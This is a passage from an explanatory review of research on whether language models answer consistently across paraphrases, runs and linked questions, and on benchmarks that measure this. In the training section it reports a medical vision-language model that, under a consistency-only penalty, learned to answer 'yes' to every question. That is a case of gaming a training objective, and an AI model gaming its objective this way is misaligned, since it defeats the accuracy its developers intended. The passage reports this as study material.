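Comparisons between models depend heavily on the method. Shi and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to make states from different layers comparable before measuring distances. Without that step, the ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original. The ranking of individual items changed less, with a correlation of 0.82, so the measure is more reliable for comparing facts within one model than for comparing models.

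### Stable states behind wrong answers

An outdated model gives wrong answers, so the argument about old data depends on whether errors can have stable states too. Shi and colleagues say in their appendix that errors can, because neither measure uses the correct answers, but they report no separate results for items a model got wrong. Their main test excludes items the model answered incorrectly at the start.

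The smallest Gemma 3 model solved only 2.2% of the mathematics problems, yet its stability score on them was 0.684, higher than that of any Qwen2.5 or OLMo-2 model. This does not show that it had stable misconceptions. The researchers recorded each model's hidden state before it began writing out its working and answer. The state at that point may mostly reflect which problem the model has read, and a paraphrase does not change the problem.

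When Shi and colleagues replaced a fact with another of the same kind, the scores changed more than after a rewording. But the new fact had a different subject as well as a different answer, so the internal state could have been responding to either difference.

A more direct test would use only wrong answers and compare errors that a model repeats in every wording with errors that change between wordings. If the model's internal states were more stable for the repeated errors, that would support the idea that they come from one representation. Since the stability scores can be computed without an answer key, the test would also work on a historical model such as talkie.

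### Whether matching answers share a representation

If two answers come from one stored fact, changing that fact should change both. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to several 7-billion-parameter models, all now superseded, in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*. They edited a model's weights so that it gave a false answer in one language, then asked the same question in 12 others.

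Agreement was much more common than sharing. When BLOOM, a multilingual model, could produce a fact in one language, it could also produce it in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. In most models, agreement was higher between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among Cyrillic languages, but edits carried over more often among Cyrillic languages.

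The low figures may be partly due to the editing, since direct edits also spread poorly in Slocum and colleagues' tests. An edit that fails to spread may have missed part of a shared representation. But Ifergan and colleagues found similar patterns with three editing methods, so a fault in any one method is a less likely explanation.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, kept the language the same and changed the task. They followed 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. If models use a single store of facts for every task, a model that can name France's capital in reply to an open question should also be able to pick it from a list, provided it can handle multiple-choice questions at all. In 47.9% of testable cases, the fact did not appear in the second task when it should have.

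Some of these failures have a simpler explanation. Elhelo and colleagues treated a model as able to do a task once it could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts that way, so it might still have been bad at it. Recognising an answer in a list also takes less knowledge than producing it. Facts carried over much more often when they first appeared in tasks where the model had to produce the answer than in tasks where it only had to choose or judge.

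The researchers then searched four finished models for small sets of components that a model needed for one fact in one task. For facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a set in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on the set's own task, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other tasks. This is good evidence that the model uses some separate components for different tasks. It is weaker evidence that the tasks share no components, because the search favoured components that affected only one task and would tend to miss shared ones.

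Step-by-step reasoning could partly make up for the loss of a task's own components. In Gemma-2-9B, switching them off cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. When it reasoned, the model seems to have reached the fact through components it normally uses for other tasks.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared questions asked alone with the same questions asked as part of a longer request. In four small Qwen models, the sets of components behind the two answers overlapped by 31.6% when both answers were correct and 27.2% when only one was. We would expect a difference in this direction if correct answers drew on a shared representation, but the difference is small. The overlap was low even when both answers were correct, though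 some of the components that weren't shared may only have handled the different sentences around the fact.

### Why a rephrasing changes the answer

Reading information from a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it. The truth probes for implanted facts and the board positions in Othello models illustrated this. A stronger test is to replace the state and see whether the answer changes.

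Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained Pythia-410M, a very small model, on facts about invented countries, always in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." It completed these sentences correctly 99.5% of the time, but never gave the right capital after the prompt "- Capital of X:". A second copy had the same training on these countries, but had first been trained on other countries in five forms, one of which matched the new prompt except for the dash. It answered the new prompt correctly 97.7% of the time.

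The first copy had therefore learned the facts but not how to retrieve them from that prompt. When the researchers replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the one from the familiar sentence, accuracy on the failing prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on the familiar sentence from 99.7% to 2.3%. States taken from a question about a different country (95.1%) or a question about a currency (94.6%) worked almost as well. The swap evidently supplied a signal to retrieve something, while the fact itself came from elsewhere in the model.

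Shi and colleagues made similar swaps in larger models, and their results show when the answer itself enters the hidden state. They took a rephrased question and inserted the hidden state from either the original question or the original wording of another question of the same kind. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly.

| Where in the model they made the swap | State from the same item (%) | State from a different item (%) |
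|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% of the way through | 38 | 36 |
| 50% to 75% | 64 | 34 |
| Last quarter | 87 | 7 |

Halfway through the model's layers, a state from another item helped about as much as one from the same item, which fits what Jang and colleagues found. In the last quarter of the layers, only a state from the same item helped. By then the model is about to turn the state into a word, so replacing the state is close to replacing the answer. Shi and colleagues measure stability in these same layers, which makes its link to later accuracy less surprising.

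Rewording a prompt can also weaken a model's internal representation of the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads produced output that corresponded to words for the task, such as "opposite" when the task was to find antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. The heads were less active when the model failed, and strengthening them corrected some failures.

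In one case, the prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, and prompts with this ambiguous pair strengthened the heads for "country" and weakened those for "producer". The model may well have known that Dodge made the car.

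Translation can cause errors at a later stage, after the model has reached the right answer. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada. Its middle layers pointed to "Ottawa", in English, but it answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Across many facts, the hidden states for different languages grew more alike up to the middle layers, then separated as the model moved toward an answer in a particular language. A shortcut past the last layers improved both accuracy and consistency. Llama 2 is an old model trained mostly on English, so newer ones may fail differently.

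## Agents that reach the same wrong answer every time

Most people who use a language model can't inspect its hidden states, but they can run it several times and check whether the results agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because some errors recur on every run.

### Ten attempts at each question

An *agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, and reads the result. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents 200 questions that each required facts from two of ten supplied paragraphs. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a paragraph or submit an answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The prompt never changed between attempts, so a model's attempts at the same question differed only because of random sampling.

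Mehta measured consistency by the agents' actions. A question counted as consistent for a model if the model's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they followed four or more. Suppose seven runs search once, retrieve a paragraph and answer, while the other three retrieve a second paragraph before answering. That makes two sequences, so the question counts as consistent even if the final answers differ.

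The table shows how often the models were correct. The last three columns give the gap between consistent and inconsistent questions in percentage points.

| Model | Correct when consistent (%) | Correct when inconsistent (%) | Gap on easy questions | Gap on hard questions | Gap on hard questions, looser scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 41.2 | +16.5 | −4.2 | +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 53.1 | +6.8 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
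| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 60.3 | −0.5 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 64.7 | +11.2 | −5.6 | +8.9 |

Much of the overall gap comes from difficulty, because easy questions tend to produce both short, predictable searches and right answers. Mehta called a question easy if the four models averaged at least 80% accuracy on it, and hard if they averaged less than 40%. The gaps were much smaller within these groups. Adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Claude was already consistent and correct on about two-thirds of the questions, which left little variation to measure.

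The 36 hard questions and four models make 144 cases. The models were consistent in 61 of them, and in 52 of the 61 their most common answer failed the scoring. An answer passed only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so "Pasek and Paul" failed against "Pasek & Paul". One annotator judged about 30% of the 52 failed answers to be correct, which leaves about 36 of the 61, or roughly 60%, wrong. A looser rule based on shared words made the gap positive for all four models.

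The figures show that an agent can repeat the same steps and still be wrong, with nothing in its behaviour to warn the user. They aren't evidence that consistency makes an error more likely, because a high error rate was expected on these questions. A question was classed as hard if the same four models usually failed it, and the strict scoring probably put some questions in the hard group by rejecting right answers from every model.

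Claude was the most consistent model, and its errors were the hardest to detect from inconsistency. It was consistent in 61% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. Taking a majority vote over three runs therefore raised accuracy by no more than two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models, which reached 87% to 88% accuracy on the 54% to 62% of questions they still answered. For Gemini, this rule raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, even though its actions had been the best guide to its errors, so consistent actions and consistent answers evidently don't always occur together. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that using the same tools in the same order predicted success, while variation in the details passed to those tools did not matter.

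These results are compatible with the idea that consistent errors can come from a unified internal model, but they give it little support. The agents received the same prompt every time, which is the least demanding consistency test. Mehta suggests that one wrong action early in a run commits an agent to a wrong path, and an agent that always begins with the same poor search will repeat its mistake whatever facts it has stored.

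### Whether consistency is almost correctness

In *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". They argue that most training text is correct because developers clean it to match what people know, but that a model's answers vary because it learns this text only as a set of probabilities. Making the model more consistent strengthens the answers it already favours, including the wrong ones. They expect accuracy to rise overall because more of these answers are right than wrong, but they don't claim that every consistent answer is right.

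Making a model more consistent can raise its overall accuracy while making it wrong every time on some questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 90 of them, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. The other ten concern a common misconception, and on those it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the misconception 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. If it instead always gives its most frequent answer to each question, its overall accuracy rises to 90%, but its accuracy on the ten questions falls from 30% to zero. The model is equally consistent on both groups, so a user can't tell from its consistency which group a question belongs to.

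The hypothesis describes what happens on average, and it fails where most of the training text supports a wrong answer. This can happen with misconceptions, outdated facts such as a former mayor listed as the current one, and errors copied from one document to another. A wrong date on a hundred websites may come from a single mistake, and repetition does not make it correct. A set of beliefs can also be coherent but false, as Ptolemy's astronomy was.

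In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) compared errors on two multiple-choice tests that were about equally hard for models. They varied the prompts and called an answer persistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave the same choice at least 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, which its creators built around widespread misconceptions, most errors were persistent. On Med-HALT, a medical test, many more changed with the prompt. This fits the idea that misconceptions in the training text produce stable errors. But part of the difference may come from how the prompts were varied. For TruthfulQA, they changed only the order of the worked examples, whereas for Med-HALT they shuffled the answer options, and some models choose an option more often because of its position.

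### Errors that consistency checks miss

Many tools for detecting a model's errors sample several answers and raise a warning if the answers differ. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that such tools cannot detect. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong first answer. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

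A detector based on disagreement scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating right answers from inconsistent errors, where 0.5 is guessing, but 0.36 to 0.54 at separating them from self-consistent errors. The lower score follows partly from the definition, since self-consistent errors have no disagreement to detect, while some of the right answers did vary. The more informative result is that detectors using other signals, such as the probability of the answer or the model's hidden states, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

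A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, and adding a signal from another model improved detection in every comparison. If most of these errors came from mistakes repeated across the web, the two models should have shared more of them. Many may therefore come from how a particular model learned rather than from its data, though Tan and colleagues leave the cause open.

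Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, varied the wording as well as the random sampling. For each wrong answer from two open models, they checked whether any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produced the right one. With about ten rewordings, at least one variation did so for 62% of the errors and none did for 36%. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", the share of persistent, confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, because the model expressed uncertainty in most of those cases. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

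An error is persistent in this sense if the model never gets the answer right, even if it gives a different wrong answer each time. It need not be a shared error, so it is not by itself evidence of a single stored belief. (The paper calls these errors "confabulations", a word that other researchers use for errors that vary at random.)

A model's internal activity may reveal some doubt that doesn't show in its answers. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), agreement between samples was almost useless for finding errors among answers that two models gave with at least 95% confidence, scoring 0.52 and 0.54. A measure of how the remaining probability was spread over other words scored 0.73 and 0.69 on the same models.

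### One answer to everything

The simplest way for a model to be consistent without understanding is to give the same answer to every question. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz's small model did this when it answered "equivalent" to every pair of sentences. A test can detect this by including questions with different right answers.

Real systems can have a milder version of this fault, in which they ignore only part of their input. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Of the four, SlideChat changed its answers least when the questions were paraphrased. Yet its accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers removed the slide or replaced it with the wrong one, so its answers seem to have come mostly from the text of the questions. Paraphrasing could not have shown this, because it does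 not change the slide.

### A table of answers

A program could store every likely wording of each question, with the same answer for all wordings of that question. It would name different mayors for different towns, so it would pass the test that exposes a program that gives the same answer to every question. Covering 1,000 towns with 10,000 wordings each would require ten million entries.

Linked questions, such as which of two mayors took office first, expose a system that looks up a stored answer for each wording of a question. A set of 1,000 towns has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so at 10,000 wordings each the table needs about five billion more entries. Questions about three mayors involve 166 million combinations before any rewording. A system that stores 1,000 dates and can compare them needs no new entries. No finite test rules out a large enough table, but each new kind of linked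 question makes one less plausible. An examiner can also state in the prompt that a town has just elected someone else and see whether the answers to linked questions change, which they would not if they came from fixed entries.

Training can make language models behave more like lookup tables, as it did when Slocum and colleagues used only paraphrases of a single description. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw something similar when they trained models on just eight mathematics problems. A small Llama model came close to its best training score after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on a separate set of problems. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302 steps and had gained 29.7 points by then. During training, many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them, so it had apparently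 memorised those answers.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train for consistency directly. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Before this training, the model changed its answer to 14.6% of questions when they were rephrased. Their first method penalised only differences between the probabilities the model gave for two wordings of a question. The model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which reduced the penalty almost to zero but lowered accuracy to chance.

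They then added a second penalty for wrong answers:

loss = *D*(*p*, *p*′) − λ[log *p*(*y*) + log *p*′(*y*)].

Here *p* and *p*′ are the model's probabilities under the two wordings, *D* measures how far apart they are, *y* is the correct answer, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. A model that always says "yes" now gets a large penalty whenever the correct answer is "no". With this version, the share of answers that changed fell to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three questions out of 158.

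That method needs correct answers to train on. A common alternative samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is right. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the models specialised in mathematics improved. A general Qwen model trained on science questions got better at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it moved towards a single output.

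*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why majority rewards can still work. Each training step combines many problems. If the majority is wrong for a different reason on each one, the errors push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel, but errors that have something in common add up. When the researchers took correct labels and reversed about 30% of them at random, the average direction of training didn't change. When they reversed a similar share according to the length of the response, it pointed slightly away from the right direction. Wilson and colleagues experimented only with mathematics, but they expect majority rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions, which are also a problem for Liang and colleagues' hypothesis.

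Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, improved both consistency and accuracy without any correct answers. For each training example, their method does the following:

1. It puts the example to the model in 4 to 15 wordings and finds the majority answer, skipping the example if no answer has more than half the votes.
2. It trains the model to give that answer in every wording.
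3. It moves the probabilities for dissenting and less confident wordings towards those for the wordings that support the majority most confidently.

Across 11 datasets, agreement rose by an average of 11.6 points. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that is low for a model that always gives the same answer, rose by 8.9 points on average and improved on nine of the datasets. An earlier method, which pulled all the wordings towards their average, slightly reduced agreement and raised F1 by only 1.4 points. The gains held for wordings that Hejabi and colleagues had left out of training, so the model had not just memorised the ones it saw.

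But these tests still asked the model to do the same tasks in different words. An examiner who wants to know whether such training has made a model's knowledge consistent, or only its replies, needs to test for a kind of agreement that the training did not reward, such as agreement between answers to related questions. The same problem arose with training on measures of belief.

### Why consistency still counts as evidence

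The constant answerer, the table and the model trained to agree are all consistent without understanding. Consistency is therefore not sufficient for understanding, but it can still count as evidence of it.

Take the earlier rates of agreement, 95% for a unified model and 30% for separate habits, and add a constant answerer, which always agrees. Suppose an examiner starts by giving these three possibilities chances of 50%, 45% and 5%. If the answers to two wordings agree, the chance of a unified model becomes

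(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 72%.

The probability that the system is a constant answerer also rises, but only from 5% to about 8%. Asking one question with a different right answer can then rule this out, which raises the probability of a unified model to 78% if the other two kinds of system are equally likely to answer it correctly.

Consistency is also evidence of correctness in many ordinary cases. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) found support for this on eight datasets covering questions, summaries and database queries.

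Training a language model to answer paraphrases consistently makes its consistency weaker evidence of a unified model, because separate habits may then agree almost as often as answers from a unified model would. An examiner who doesn't know whether the developer trained for consistency should therefore give little weight to a high consistency score.

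## Benchmarks that ask each question in several versions

Most benchmarks include only one of the many ways each question could be worded. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, estimated how likely a model's answer is to stay correct, or stay incorrect, when a question is reworded. They took 1,000 reasoning problems from existing benchmarks and collected 7,782 valid paraphrases from crowdworkers. In most of the problems, a model reads about a situation and decides whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if a woman throws a bowling ball, the fact that it falls in the gutter makes it less likely that she is getting a strike.

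### Two models with 80% accuracy

Srikanth and colleagues define *paraphrastic consistency* as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. If a model gets a share θ of a problem's paraphrases right, two paraphrases picked at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². The score is the average over all problems:

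*P* = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²].

Three imaginary models with the same accuracy can have very different scores.

| Model | What it gets right | Accuracy | Paraphrastic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Every paraphrase of 80% of problems, none of the others | 80% | 1 |
| Uneven | 80% of the paraphrases of every problem | 80% | 0.68 |
| Mixed | Every paraphrase of 60% of problems, half the paraphrases of the others | 80% | 0.80 |

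For the steady model, θ is always 1 or 0, so every problem scores 1. For the uneven model, every problem scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An ordinary benchmark would rate the two models equally, even though the steady model fails certain problems in every wording, while the uneven model can solve every problem in some wordings but not others.

A model with accuracy *a* cannot score below 1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.68 at 80% accuracy and 0.92 at 96%. A score of 0.92 is therefore good for a model that is right 80% of the time but the worst possible for one that is right 96% of the time. To allow for this, Srikanth and colleagues also calculate the share of the variation in a model's results that comes from the wording, which is (1 − *P*) / [2*a*(1 − *a*)]. This share is 0% for the steady model, 100% for the uneven one and 62.5% for the mixed one.

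The most accurate model tested, a long-outdated version of RoBERTa, scored about 0.9. Consistency rose sharply as RoBERTa models were trained on more general text, especially early on, but further training on the task itself did not have the same effect.

The measure counts two wrong answers as agreement. This is harmless on Srikanth and colleagues' problems, which have only two possible answers, so two wrong answers to the same problem are always identical. It matters a great deal on open questions, where wrong answers can differ. A model that gives the capital of Portugal as Porto in one wording and Seville in another would get full credit for consistency, as would a model that says Porto both times. Repeating the same wrong answer can be strong evidence of a single stored belief, but the measure cannot distinguish this from giving two different wrong answers.

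A benchmark can avoid this by saving the answers themselves and sorting each pair into one of four groups. Suppose the results are:

- both right, 70%
- one right and one wrong, 16%
- the same wrong answer twice, 10%
- two different wrong answers, 4%

Accuracy is then 70 + 16/2 = 78%. Paraphrastic consistency is 0.84, but the answers match in only 80% of pairs. When both answers are wrong, they match 10 times out of 14, or 71%. An examiner can compare this 71% with how often two unrelated models give the same wrong answer to these questions, since some wrong answers are likely for any model.

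### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark meant to measure how reliably models do things that people find easy. Its main score requires a model to succeed on several versions of a question. The name plays on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert knowledge.

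Kelly and colleagues began with popular social media posts about models' elementary mistakes, and used a pilot set of 500 prompts to identify 23 skills, such as counting objects or following a rule exactly. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that each test one skill. One seed shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and failing it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

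The final benchmark covers 20 of the skills and has 136 families of four questions. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model is given four attempts at each question and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

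The researchers ran each question six times. The usual way to estimate the chance that four tries all succeed is to calculate the share of possible sets of four tries that contain no mistakes. Six tries give 15 such sets. If one try is wrong, only five of the 15 contain no mistakes, so the score for that question falls to a third.

On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under the stricter rule, they passed 85.8% of families on average. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which was outside the top five, passed 73.7%, and the lowest-scoring model passed 18.6%.

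The fall from about 97% to 86% is much smaller than it would be if mistakes fell at random. In that case, a model that answered each question correctly 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The leading models' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of the families. Still, about one family in seven contains a question that the model sometimes gets wrong, which matters to anyone relying on it for such a task.

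Current models differ much more in how reliably they solve problems than in whether they can solve them at all. Kelly and colleagues also used a lenient score, which counts a family as solved if the model solves it at least once. Twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had lenient scores between 98.5% and 100%, but their strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found something similar when agents had to diagnose the causes of faults, with three attempts at each case. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only two to seven percentage points, but it cut the share solved on only some attempts from 32–36% to 7–8%.

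Humanity's First Exam is less informative about whether models have unified pictures of the world. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting. A model that miscounts mugs in a photograph has usually failed to perceive them correctly, regardless of what information it has stored about mugs. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text.

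Many of the variants are different questions with different answers, so a right answer to one and a wrong answer to another don't necessarily contradict each other. Because a family passes only when every answer is correct, a model that repeats one wrong answer 16 times scores the same as a model that gives 16 different wrong answers. The benchmark measures dependable accuracy, which matters to users, but anyone studying whether a model's mistakes are coherent would have to look at the individual answers.

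Kelly and colleagues chose seeds that some model had already failed, so models would probably do better on a random selection of easy questions. Faisal reports that the human raters also missed some questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, although every seed in the final set had at least three correct answers from four raters.

### Finding errors without an answer key

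Humanity's First Exam needs a correct answer for every question. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes where the examiner has no correct answers. This happens when a system is better than any available judge, as in chess, or when nobody can know the answer yet, as in forecasting. They used rules that any correct set of answers must obey:

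- *Chess.* A position and its mirror image are worth the same, provided that neither side can still castle. A strong chess engine sometimes gave such equivalent positions opposing values.
- *Forecasting.* A sports record can improve or stay the same, but it cannot get worse. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, forecast records that did get worse.
- *Legal decisions.* A longer criminal record should not help a defendant. In one case, an AI judge granted bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the record.

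Suppose a model forecasts that the men's 100-metre record will be 9.50 seconds in 2035 and 9.55 seconds in 2040. Nobody knows yet what either record will be, but the two forecasts cannot both come true.

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, whatever the facts turn out to be. But agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, because false answers can also be compatible with one another. Forecasts of 9.00 seconds for 2035 and 8.90 for 2040 satisfy the rule, though both are almost certainly wrong.

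Contradictory answers can be used to calculate a minimum error rate without an answer key. If a question has one right answer and a model's most common answer appears *m* times across *n* wordings, at least *n* − *m* of its answers are wrong. Model B, which named one mayor three times and two other people once each, must have made at least two mistakes in five answers. Model A gave the same name five times, so its minimum is zero, although all five answers were wrong. Averaging (*n* − *m*)/*n* over many questions gives a lower bound on the model's error rate, but the true rate may be far higher.

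Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed the forecasting checks further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured the size of a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first candidate wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. Anyone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins.

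A forecaster's consistency on these checks correlated with its later *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened (1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not). Consistency can therefore indicate how good a forecaster is before the outcomes are known. It can also be badly misleading, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, yet does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A benchmark of this kind should also check that the forecasts vary from question to question.

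### Writing and checking the versions

The source of the paraphrases affects how consistent a model appears. Srikanth and colleagues produced another 7,295 valid paraphrases with GPT-3 and a specialised paraphrasing program, then compared them with human-written ones. On three of their four sets of problems, RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases. The human ones differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar. People had also seen the whole problem, while the programs saw only the sentences they had to reword. A benchmark with only automatic paraphrases may therefore make a model look more consistent than it is. Having each model write its own paraphrases, as with GPT-3.5, may have the same drawback, even though it makes misunderstandings less likely.

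Human paraphrases can also change too much. Srikanth and colleagues allowed "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a version of "The man got a discount" because both make it more likely that the man is smiling. The right answer stays the same, but the coupon sentence adds details. A model could reasonably be more confident about one than the other, so a benchmark of strict rephrasings should leave such pairs out.

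People also have to check that the versions are valid. One of the paper's authors read every paraphrase, and three other people checked a sample of 100. Their agreement on which were valid was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If 5% of the versions in a benchmark change the right answer, about 10% of pairs (1 − 0.95²) contain at least one faulty version. A perfectly consistent model could appear to contradict itself on nearly all of those pairs.

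Benchmark designers should also keep some versions secret, since developers can train a model on any published ones. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has published 112 of the exam's 544 questions and kept the other 432 private.

### Random variation and the number of versions

A model may change its answer because of the new wording or because of chance. The uneven model in the first table might have an 80% chance of success whatever the wording, or its knowledge might be form-dependent, so that it always succeeds with four wordings out of five and always fails with the fifth. Its paraphrastic consistency is 0.68 in both cases. Repeating the same wording distinguishes these cases, because the results of two identical runs will match 68% of the time in the first and every time in the second.

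Every benchmark that rewords questions should also include some identical repeats. Even when a model is set to always choose the most probable next token, the software that runs it introduces small differences that can change its answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated a test of 902 mathematics questions, with 6,596 wordings in total, without changing any settings. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. For Qwen3 8B, this changed the estimated reliability for 11.6% of the questions, because each question had only about seven wordings. A small difference between two models' consistency scores may come entirely from such noise.

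Comparing models on one run is even riskier when a model's score varies a lot between runs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the Codex agent running on Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases on its three attempts. A competing agent solved between 66% and 71%, so either agent could have come out ahead in a single run.

Detecting rare failures takes many more repeats. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt that shows no failures in a few tries can still fail sometimes. A model that fails a question 5% of the time has a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of getting through six tries without a mistake. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data science task about 100 times. If there are no failures in 100 tries, an examiner can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3%. Few benchmarks can run this many tries for every wording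 of every question, so it makes most sense to do so where a single failure would have serious consequences.

The number of versions of each question a benchmark needs depends on its purpose. Suppose an examiner can collect at most 2,000 answers from the mixed model, which is steady on 60% of problems and no better than a coin toss on the rest.

| Design | Margin of error for average consistency | Chance that a coin-toss problem looks steady |
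|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems, 2 versions each | ±2.5 points | 50% |
| 200 problems, 10 versions each | ±3.5 points | 0.2% |

Using two versions of many problems is better for comparing models overall, while using more versions of fewer problems is better for finding which facts a model can retrieve only in some wordings. Humanity's First Exam uses four versions of each question as a compromise. It has only 136 of these four-question families, so the margin of error on a score of 86% could be as large as six points, and small differences between the leading models mean little. The published margins are correctly calculated by resampling whole families, since four similar questions provide less information than four unrelated ones.

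Scores that depend on the best or worst version are not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of versions per question. Faghih and colleagues report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, and define the *reliability gap* as that share minus the share it gets right in every wording. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each wording will get all four versions of a question right 66% of the time, but all ten versions only 35% of the time. The same model therefore has a larger reliability gap on a benchmark with more versions.

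Faghih and colleagues also treat the best-case score as a rough upper limit on what a model knows. That is reasonable for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model guessing at random would get at least one of four versions of a question right 68% of the time.

### Including linked questions

To test whether a model uses the same stored fact for different tasks, a benchmark can ask a few linked questions about each fact and score the answers against the model's earlier answer, as in the test with the mile record. Adding more paraphrases cannot show this.

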